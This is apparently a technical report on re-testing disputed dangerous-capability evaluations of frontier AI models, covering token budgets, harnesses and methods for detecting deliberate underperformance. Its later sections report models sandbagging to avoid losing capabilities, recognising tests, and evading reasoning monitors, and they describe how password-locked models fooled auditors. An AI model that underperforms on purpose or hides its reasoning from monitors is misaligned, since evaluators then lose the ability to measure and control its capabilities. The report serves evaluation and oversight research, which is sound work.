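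The losses can be much larger. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific research, found that accuracy on one group of questions rose from near zero to roughly two-thirds when models could use tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite analyses in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. These errors come partly from the model itself, so a tester can't attribute all of them to the set-up.

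### Refusals and broken tasks

Many scoring programs record a refusal as a failure because they check only for the right answer. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how much this can distort a result. AISI examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cyber tasks. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typically submitted its refusal as an answer, using the submission tool 60,000 times over 710 attempts. AISI noticed because many of that model's transcripts were about 800 messages long, and nearly all the messages were apologies.

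Other models refused less openly. They made an initial attempt, then declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and stopped using tools. It is hard to tell from this behaviour whether a model was unwilling, was stuck or had mistaken the situation for a chat. The model could also have been sandbagging, which needs separate checks.

The cleanest way to avoid refusals is to test a helpful-only version of the model. If the evaluator cannot get one, it should count refused attempts separately and state that they provide no evidence about ability. AISI suggests that clearer instructions, or a better automatic prompt to continue, might help a model that merely stops early.

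A broken task is one that no model could pass as it stands, or one that marks good answers wrong. The signs are a missing file, a dead web address or a correct answer scored zero. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in a set of METR's tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict marking in another benchmark that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. In their own study of simulated airline customer service, errors and ambiguities in the tasks understated by nearly 50% how often an agent succeeded five times out of five.

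A model's complaint about a task is a reason to check the task, but not proof that the task is broken. One model in AISI's study wrote a long, emotional farewell saying that it had no access to the program files it needed. The tester has to find out whether the files were there. The best check is to have a person complete the task, or to run a known solution, in exactly the environment the model had. After repairing a task, the tester should rerun it for every model in the comparison.

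NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the international network of AI institutes, warns that the model itself may also run in a degraded state because someone has compressed it to save computing power or set it up wrongly. It recommends trying a few tasks and comparing the scores with the developer's. Settings can also fail without any obvious sign. AISI set two models to a high level of reasoning and found that they barely used it.

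### Too few attempts, no further training and later discoveries

A single attempt is too few if a model succeeds once and fails four times with the same set-up, or if its failed attempts take different routes and some nearly work. Running more attempts is easy, but the report should give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of tasks the model solved at least once. If it gives only the second figure, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts looks as good as one that always succeeds.

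A lack of fine-tuning is harder to see. The clearest hint is that the model handles each part of a task but keeps making the same mistake in putting them together, however the tester words the instructions. The tester can then train it on successful solutions to practice tasks and test it on different ones. If it still fails, that is fairly strong evidence that it is below the threshold, because most attackers without the weights could not do as much. But if the first transcripts show only confusion, nobody can tell from them whether training would have helped.

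Transcripts from the first test contain no sign of techniques discovered later. The first testers were not at fault for missing these techniques, and their finding may have been reasonable at the time. AISI lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. A developer can make retesting cheaper by keeping the tasks and the harness along with the checkpoint.

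A test can also have several of these faults at once, each of them minor. In an example from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), nine separate choices in a set-up each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If their effects are independent, the test captures only 63% of that performance (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). In practice the effects aren't independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and a strength in one part of the set-up can make up for a weakness in another.

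### AISI's study of token budgets

When a token budget is too small, the run ends while the model is still doing useful work. Turtayev and colleagues found that agents limited to ten turns had often discovered the flag but had no turns left to submit it. The same limit can lower one model's score without affecting another's. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none.

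AISI published the most thorough study of token budgets in 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the results, and McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the technical details. They ran six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Largest budget per attempt |
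|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 100 | 10 million |

All the models used the same simple harness with compaction. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit more than one answer per attempt. It received feedback on whether its answers were correct in five of the attempts, and only confirmation that the harness had saved them in the other five. The researchers added cyber results that AISI had already collected in much the same way. In those tests, ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens, and five had tried a simulated company network called The Last Ones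 with up to 100 million.

About 8% of the cyber tasks, roughly six, were solved only in attempts that used 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 5 million would have recorded all of them as tasks the models could not solve. On the software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance by about 25%. Performance on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 22% with up to 5 million tokens.

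The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. In AISI's data, agents generally need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to be the ones that matter for a danger threshold.

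AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours.

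Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. The time horizons of models released over the past year grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. A developer that keeps last year's budget for consistency will probably underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

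On HealthBench, however, longer attempts barely helped. Every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suspects that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and that this isn't possible with a medical question. If that is right, a bigger budget will help more in a re-test of a cyber finding than in a re-test of a biology finding based on written questions.

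The size of the gain also depends on where the first testers stopped. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro use up to about 16 million tokens, and when McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled that, the score rose by only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, they found a gain of 1.3 points beyond the highest published limit. On FrontierMath, where testers commonly stop at 1 million tokens, a tenfold increase added 11.7 points on average, although they used only 12 problems.

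The study's scoring favors the models because it counted an attempt as a success if any of the submitted answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. This hardly matters for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Someone following an AI model's instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks to find out whether they worked, so scoring the model by the best of many answers would overstate the help that person got.

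The study is also conservative because it used one plain harness and did not tailor it to each benchmark. A better harness might have produced larger gains, perhaps even on HealthBench.

### Capability curves and lower bounds

A capability curve shows how a model's score rises with the budget. To draw one, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the final score of each attempt and the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Suppose there are *N* attempts, that attempt *i* ends with score *s*ᵢ, and that it first reaches that score after *κ*ᵢ tokens. The height of the curve at budget *t* is then

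S(t) = (1/N) × (the sum of sᵢ over all attempts with κᵢ ≤ t).

On a simple pass-or-fail benchmark, S(t) is the share of attempts that succeed within *t* tokens. It cannot fall as *t* increases, because a success still counts at every larger *t*.

An attempt that runs out of tokens scores zero, though some of these attempts would have succeeded with more. If the score is still rising with the token budget when testing stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A steep rise at the cut-off means the tester has probably stopped well short of the model's limit, which the final score alone doesn't show.

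McFadyen and colleagues measure the steepness by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain in score by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in token budget gives the number of percentage points the score would gain from a tenfold increase if the curve kept its slope. A result below 1 is treated as nearly flat. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Dividing the 3-point gain by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, gives 10 points per tenfold increase, so a developer could not reasonably call 43% a ceiling. In AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above the cut-off of 1 at 50 million tokens.

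*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers AISI's two simulated networks, reports the same kind of growth with no plateau. OpenAI cites the result that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on these networks by up to 59%.

A flat curve is better evidence, but only of what the model can do with that harness. A model that has lost track of its work may keep using tokens without making progress, which flattens the curve. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because it had run out of ability, and Mythos Preview probably did so because it had already completed most of the 32 steps.

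The transcripts help show whether an attempt failed because the model ran out of tokens or because it got stuck on one answer. Without feedback, unsuccessful attempts at FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro nearly always ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ended because the tokens ran out. More tokens are the obvious fix only for attempts that ran out of them. When a model repeats itself, fresh attempts or a different harness are more likely to help.

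Making fresh attempts does not have to use more compute. The researchers compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them worked. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. It lowered the rate for some of the newest models because the short attempts no longer had enough tokens to make progress. A re-tester with enough compute should therefore try both long attempts and many attempts.

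How an agent uses its tokens also matters. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks with a budget of 5,000 tokens. The model solved 73% by reasoning alone, 78% by choosing among repeated answers and 93% when it could run and correct its code. This was a small test of an old model, but it suggests why a large budget cannot make up for a harness that gives the model no feedback.

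### A harness that fits the claim

Much of the argument over a re-test's harness comes from two legitimate aims that need different set-ups. Testers comparing the capabilities of two models should give both the same harness and budget. For testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all, OpenAI's guidance calls for the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably have. A below-threshold finding is a claim about whether a model has a dangerous capability, so re-testers should be free to change the harness.

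Developers often run standardised tests to compare each model with its predecessor. The scores can be sound for that comparison but useless as support for a below-threshold finding. OpenAI concedes this when it calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

### A procedure for the re-test

AISI's protocol checklist for elicitation experiments starts with a baseline and a small pilot study. It then covers fixing what the institute calls egregious failures, making sure the model has suitable tools and trying different prompts. AISI's researchers report the changes that failed as well as those that worked. Applying the checklist to a disputed finding gives six steps.

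1. **Reproduce the first result.** Use the original tasks, harness and budget. If the score comes out very different, look for the reason before improving anything, because the two sides may not be testing the same thing. Missing details often make this step difficult. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that described how testers had run these five benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit.
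2. **Read the failed attempts.** Sort them by cause, such as a refusal, a missing tool, a broken task, lost context or an exhausted budget. There may be too many for people to read, so another AI model can scan the rest, as long as a person checks a sample of its labels. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as an open question how much less reliable these scans become as transcripts get longer.
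3. **Fix the gross faults and run the original test again.** This gives a corrected baseline. If the score has already crossed the indicative threshold, the dispute was about a bug, and the developer can confirm that for itself.
4. **Improve the harness on practice tasks.** NAAIMES recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Log every change with the reason for it and its effect, and don't look at the final group.
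5. **Raise the budget until scores level off.** Do this on the practice tasks too. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point beyond which extra compute stops bringing harder tasks within a model's reach. If the money runs out first, report that the curve was still rising.
6. **Run the held-out tasks once.** Use both the corrected baseline and the improved set-up, so that the comparison covers the same tasks. If the tester looks at the result, adjusts the harness and tries again, the held-out tasks have become practice tasks.

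The last two steps protect the developer as much as the critic. A tester who keeps adjusting a harness will eventually find one that happens to suit a particular set of tasks, and the score will rise even though the model is no more capable on other tasks.

Dangerous-capability tests are often small, so splitting them three ways can leave too few tasks for the final run. A fifth of a suite of 71 tasks is 14 tasks, so a single lucky success raises the score by 7 percentage points. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and with a small suite a re-tester might do better to practise on similar public tasks and save the whole disputed suite for the final run. The practice would be somewhat less realistic, but the final run would have enough tasks to give a meaningful result.

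### How much elicitation is enough

A re-tester can always try another harness or a larger compute budget, so they need a principled place to stop. The threshold was usually set with a particular attacker in mind, and the re-tester should try about as hard as that attacker would. AISI distinguishes attackers by how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the field and how much compute they can buy.

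Compute is the easiest of these for an attacker to acquire. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* points out that raising the budget requires no technical sophistication. It may not cost much either. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of a study that AISI published in March with Irregular, puts the average cost of an attempt with 50 million tokens at about $10, and the maximum at $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500. A re-tester can therefore hardly justify stopping at 2.5 million tokens by claiming that criminals couldn't afford more.

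The expected cost of one success is often more useful than the success rate. It is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works, and OpenAI recommends reporting it. If an attempt costs $60 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $3,000 on average. Although a 2% success rate looks like failure on a benchmark, the tool is cheap for a gang that expects to extort a million dollars from a company, provided that the failed attempts don't give the gang away.

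Skill is scarcer than compute, but perhaps only slightly. Palisade's improvements to InterCode-CTF took a small team some weeks and used publicly described methods. Once someone publishes a good harness, an attacker only needs to download it. A re-tester should therefore include any technique already public, even when the threshold concerns amateurs.

Too much effort can mislead as well. Suppose a threshold is about whether a model gives significant help to a novice with a few hundred dollars, and a team of specialists spends three months and $2 million getting the model to complete the task. The result shows that the ability exists under those conditions, which may matter for a different threshold, but not that a novice could access it. OpenAI has an interest in making a similar point about tests of safeguards, but it is right that an excessive budget can overstate how likely or severe a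 problem is.

If the threshold concerns a state, an evaluator with a few weeks cannot match the resources of an intelligence agency, so it can only do its best and report the shortfall. If the threshold concerns a model acting on its own, the relevant budget is whatever the model could obtain for itself, which in the July break-in included hundreds of other agents.

The two sides may never agree on what the attacker can afford, but a capability curve makes that disagreement less damaging. The evaluator can report the model's score at each budget and mark the budgets that the developer and the critic consider realistic. If the model is below the indicative threshold at both, the disagreement about money doesn't matter. If it reaches the threshold at only one, the two sides know that their dispute is about which budget is realistic. They should also allow for falling prices, since a budget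 that only a government can afford this year may be within a criminal's reach while the same model is still on sale.

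## Checking for deliberate underperformance

A model that fails on purpose with 2 million tokens can also do so with 50 million. Its capability curve will then be flat, as it would be if the model had reached its limit, so a re-tester needs separate checks for deliberate underperformance.

### Three causes of the same low score

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test where its full ability would earn 70%. It may have chosen to hold back, perhaps because it inferred that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. Someone may have trained or instructed it to hold back. Or the model may have been willing to answer, but the developer's filters weakened or blocked its answers.

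A developer may train a model to underperform in order to fool evaluators, or may do so by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, describes two ways the accident might happen. The developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge with shallow methods that only hide it, or may train a model not to refuse openly and end up with one that quietly does worse instead. The second accident is a particular worry for helpful-only versions, because re-testers use them to avoid refusals.

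### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with hidden filters. If a request concerned frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Anthropic deliberately made Fable's answer less useful and did not tell the user. *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor*, a developer's blog post, quotes the methods listed in the original system card: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. For cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable openly passed requests to a weaker model.

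Anthropic had disclosed the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but did not tell users when it was applying the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported an outcry from researchers and developers, who thought a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't.

If the public model did badly on a test of AI research, an outside evaluator, like any other user, could not have told from its answers whether it lacked the skill or a filter had intervened. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of AI development would consist largely of the requests that the filters targeted. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research is extremely blurry, so evaluators could not easily have guessed which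 tasks to leave out.

Anthropic ran its AI research tests on Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable but without Fable's extra safeguards. An outsider with access only to Fable, the public version, could have measured a lower score than Anthropic did and wrongly confirmed that the model was below a threshold.

By June 10, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the hidden limits visible, and a spokesperson had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes filters that pass such requests to a Claude Opus model and notify the user.

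Visible filters still complicate testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that when Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable with the weaker model's work. Evaluators who used the API, the interface for programmers, got a refusal and had to either retry on Opus or score a failure, neither of which measures what Fable can do.

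The best check is to ask the developer for a list of every filter and a version of the model without them, then run the same tasks on both versions. The EU regulation on evaluations forbids restrictions that materially impede a test, which would presumably include a hidden filter. An evaluator that relies on access the developer grants voluntarily has to trust the developer's list unless it can run the weights itself.

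### Making high scores costly

Testers can check whether a model will deliberately underperform by giving it a reason to. They choose questions that it can usually answer and run them once normally, then again after telling the model that a high score will have a bad consequence, such as its developer removing the ability being tested. If the score falls, the model has sandbagged, at least under those conditions.

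Testers also need to know whether the fall in score is more than chance. They can use McNemar's test, which ignores questions that came out the same way both times. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the model gets 18 right only in the ordinary run and 4 right only when high scores have bad consequences for it. The test statistic is (18 − 4)² / (18 + 4), or about 8.9. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so the fall is probably real.

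The method has caught models deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. In results published in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Apollo reported that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's sandbagging tasks. The model scored 100% on two sets of questions whether or not it had a reason to fail, and 99.6% on another test that gave it an incentive to score below 50%.

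The 99.6% does not prove honesty, because GPT-5.5 often recognised that it might be in a test. Its reasoning showed at least moderate evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to fail, and some samples called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". The figure was 0% when the model had no reason to fail, so the incentive itself had apparently revealed the test. A model that recognises a test for sandbagging has a good reason to answer correctly, whatever it would do in a real test of dangerous capabilities.

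The result is still some evidence. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples with no such sign of awareness, GPT-5.5 would have answered more than 99% of those correctly. The remaining doubt is whether that awareness was also present in samples where GPT-5.5 did not write it down.

A newer design relies on harmless questions. In *Propensities Please* (2026), the researchers use a system prompt to give the model the goal of helping as many users as possible. They also tell it that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that stop it from pursuing this goal, so it should secretly underperform on such tests. They then give it a plainly benign task, either alone or with a note presenting the task as part of the fictional "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". Since the task is the same either way, an ordinary refusal is unlikely to explain a lower score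 with the note. But the model was told to underperform, so this design cannot show whether it would do so without being told.

All these comparisons depend on the model believing the story, caring about the consequences and trying its best in the ordinary run. A model that has learned to fail every biology test will get the same low score in both runs and appear honest.

Whether a model sandbags also depends on the type of task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models writing code sometimes stated in their reasoning that they would sandbag, then produced correct code anyway. In OpenAI's later tests on 50 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did not sandbag even when told to, but GPT-6 Astra did. Evaluators should not assume that coding tests are resistant to sandbagging.

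### Scores below chance

Psychologists use two-choice questions to test whether a patient is faking memory loss. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models.

On 100 questions with four options each, guessing should produce about 25 correct answers, and would produce 10 or fewer less than once in 5,000 tests. A score of 10 would therefore be strong evidence of sandbagging, and the tester would need only the model's answers to find it. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the right answer. Under that instruction, 58% of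 Llama-3-8B's answers were option E or F. A tester can look for such a pattern by shuffling the options.

More capable models are unlikely to underperform so obviously. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers told models to hit particular scores on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were easier to make underperform. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That drop is enough to change some conclusions about a model, but a below-chance test would miss it because the lower score is still far above chance.

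### Reading the reasoning

If a model fails on purpose, its reasoning traces may show that the failure was deliberate. An evaluator can have another AI model scan the traces for signs such as deliberate errors or concern about the consequences of a high score, and then have people read whatever it flags.

Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, score 2,440 transcripts for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and for anything else of concern. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, and the rest came from AI research and cyber tests of Mythos 5. Nine scored high enough for a researcher to review. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper effort. In two, it was designing DNA fragments that could get past the checks companies run on orders, and it stated that it did not want to optimise too hard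 for evasion. In the last, a model declined to game a benchmark.

Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final Mythos 5, and thought the helpful-only version's hesitation was unlikely to have had much effect. The hesitation is still a concern, because that version is meant to have no such reservations. The review also included none of the tests that were critical to Anthropic's decisions about thresholds, so a re-tester should read transcripts from those tests.

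The method depends on the model writing down its real reasons, and this is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI also told the two models to avoid detection on the multiple-choice test, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught almost all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Both models were told to sandbag, so the results do not show that Astra does so without instruction.

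A model may also be able to underperform deliberately without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, although it may have seen some of them in training. For Sol, the equivalent figure is 3.6 minutes. Deciding to get a question wrong probably takes less thought than solving one of these problems.

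Outside evaluators often see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. Ordinary API users get summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text, and AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Finding nothing suspicious in the remaining summaries is weak evidence that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

### AISI's auditing games

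To measure how well any of these checks work, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A tester without the password sees only poor results, but anyone who has it can show that the model still has the ability.

Taylor and colleagues used such models in a contest. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones did. The blue team could compare each of the five with a small model it knew to be honest. The team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

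The red team trained Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, to imitate a much weaker model on almost everything. The other, Oak, sandbagged only on InterCode-CTF, the hacking puzzles that Palisade Research had re-run in 2024. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Maple, for example, sometimes switched language halfway through its reasoning.

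These were the blue team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Without training it | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It had probably exaggerated its estimates, because the rules required an estimated chance of sandbagging of at least 90% for a sandbagger and no more than 50% for an honest model, but most of the estimates still pointed to the wrong answer.

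The most instructive mistake concerned Yew, a copy of the small model that the blue team already trusted, padded with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The testers expected a bigger model to do better, so they found ordinary failures suspicious. An AI tool that helped to read the transcripts also raised a suspicion on weak evidence. It suggested that Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test might be deliberate because it was so close to half.

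Better prompts did not distinguish deliberately underperforming models from honest ones either. Cedar improved less with prompting than some honest models did, and even irrelevant prompts could raise an honest model's score.

The game was harder than real testing in some respects. The red team had trained the models directly to sandbag, so they did not have to reason about it where a tester might see. The blue team also played an easier trial game, in which the sandbaggers had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team, so they cannot provide a reliable detection rate.

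### Training on a correct answer

Fine-tuning worked much better. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task that the tested model had struggled with. It trained the tested model repeatedly on that transcript and then reran the whole test. One example can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there.

One correct example was enough to bring out Cedar's full performance. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. During the game, the blue team trained Oak only on other kinds of task, saw no improvement on the puzzles, and lowered its suspicion that Oak was deliberately underperforming from 93% to 49%. A re-tester who trains a model on general coding and then clears it on cyber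 attacks could make the same mistake.

Training can also raise an honest model's score. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Most of the models trained on noughts and crosses reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves from the example. Even Oak's gain overstates what it had hidden, because the password raised its score by only 13 points.

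When a finding is disputed, the re-tester needs to know whether the model can reach the threshold, and does not have to prove why it did badly before. If one worked example raises a model's score from 40% to 70% on tasks it has not seen, someone who steals the weights can get the same improvement. An accusation of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, needs more evidence because it implies that the model or its developer deceived the first testers.

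Correct examples are harder to write for an open-ended research project than for a multiple-choice question. Testers could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, but there is nothing to reward if the model never makes one. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability. Such a model might perform well whenever its situation resembles training and fail the rest of the time.

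Training a model only to stop refusing does not reliably reveal hidden capabilities. It unlocked password-locked models in earlier studies, but in AISI's game it removed the refusals and lowered scores on most tests.

### Adding noise and looking inside

In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed damaging the model slightly to see whether its score improves. The tester adds small random changes to the weights, runs the test at several noise levels, and divides the best score by the original. A model that is not sandbagging should usually score worse, but a sandbagging model may score better if the noise disrupts whatever is making it fail before it damages the ability being tested.

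AISI tried a version of this on Cedar and Oak after the game. The best noisy score averaged 1.09 times the original when the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times when they were performing well. Models that were merely following an instruction to sandbag had typically doubled their scores. The difference between 1.09 and 1.04 was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to show whether a single model was sandbagging. Taking the best of many noisy runs also tends to push the ratio above 1 by luck. Running the test dozens of times on long agentic tasks would be very expensive.

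A probe checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception while the model answers. The blue team asked each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a simple formula to tell the two apart. It then applied the formula to the test transcripts and, as a baseline, to some ordinary conversations.

Deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tasks, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. It had some reason for doubt. Baobab's habit of using double negatives falsely triggered its probe, and Maple looked deceptive only because the baseline conversations were too few and too similar. Oak's probe did not respond even when the testers openly told Oak to sandbag, so they rightly ignored it. Telling the model to sandbag and seeing whether the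 probe responds is an easy check, and any evaluator who uses probes should run it first.

Using probes to detect sandbagging relies on the assumption that sandbagging resembles lying in the model's internal activity. This is plausible when a model deliberately gives a false answer, but less so when it fails a hacking task by trying the wrong commands, because that need not involve any false statement.

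### Models that recognise a test

A model has to recognise a dangerous-capability test before it can choose to fail it, so evaluators try to measure how often models recognise tests. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its thinking than its predecessors did, so the true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher.

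Making tests more realistic helps, but models can still recognise some of them. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, with another AI model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Dangerous-capability tests are harder to disguise than everyday coding. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the helpful-only Mythos 5 recognised the task from published studies and guessed from the required answer format that a program would mark its answer.

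In that case, recognising the test seems to have made the model more likely to help, because it treated a safety exercise as a legitimate reason to answer. Evaluation awareness can raise a score as well as lower it, so a high rate of awareness does not prove that a low score understates the model's ability.

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can try suppressing its awareness of being tested. Anthropic identified three patterns in Mythos 5's internal activity related to being tested, weakened them, and ran 200 simulated scenarios that measured behaviour, not ability. Weakening one pattern clearly reduced how often the model mentioned a test and made it misbehave somewhat more. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. A re-tester could run a capability test in the same way and see whether the score rises. But such patterns may also affect other things, such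 as how friendly the model is, so the re-tester would need to weaken unrelated patterns for comparison, as Anthropic did.

### What an evaluator can check

The three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues allow quite different checks:

| Access | Checks for sandbagging | What can still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: requests and outputs | Make high scores costly, look for scores below chance, shuffle the options, vary the prompts | A model that imitates a weaker one, and hidden filters |
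| AL2: some internals | Also see whether the model gives the right answer a high probability and then picks another | A model trained to copy a weaker one's probabilities, as Cedar was |
| AL3: full internals and further training | Also train on correct answers, add noise, use probes, suppress evaluation awareness | A model that resists training or cooperates only while someone is training it |

Full reasoning traces are useful at every level, but fine-tuning is the most valuable addition. An evaluator who must choose between more days of ordinary testing and a few days of fine-tuning access should usually choose fine-tuning. The training data should include at least one correct example of each kind of task in dispute.

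Without such checks, appointing a new evaluator does little about sandbagging, because the second evaluator tests the same weights. If the model recognises dangerous-capability tests, it can recognise the new one too. If someone trained it to fail without a password, the new evaluator won't have the password either. A different set-up might unlock the model by luck, but a re-test should not rely on that. Oak's "password", for example, was a two-space indent in the list of available tools, where the usual format had four.

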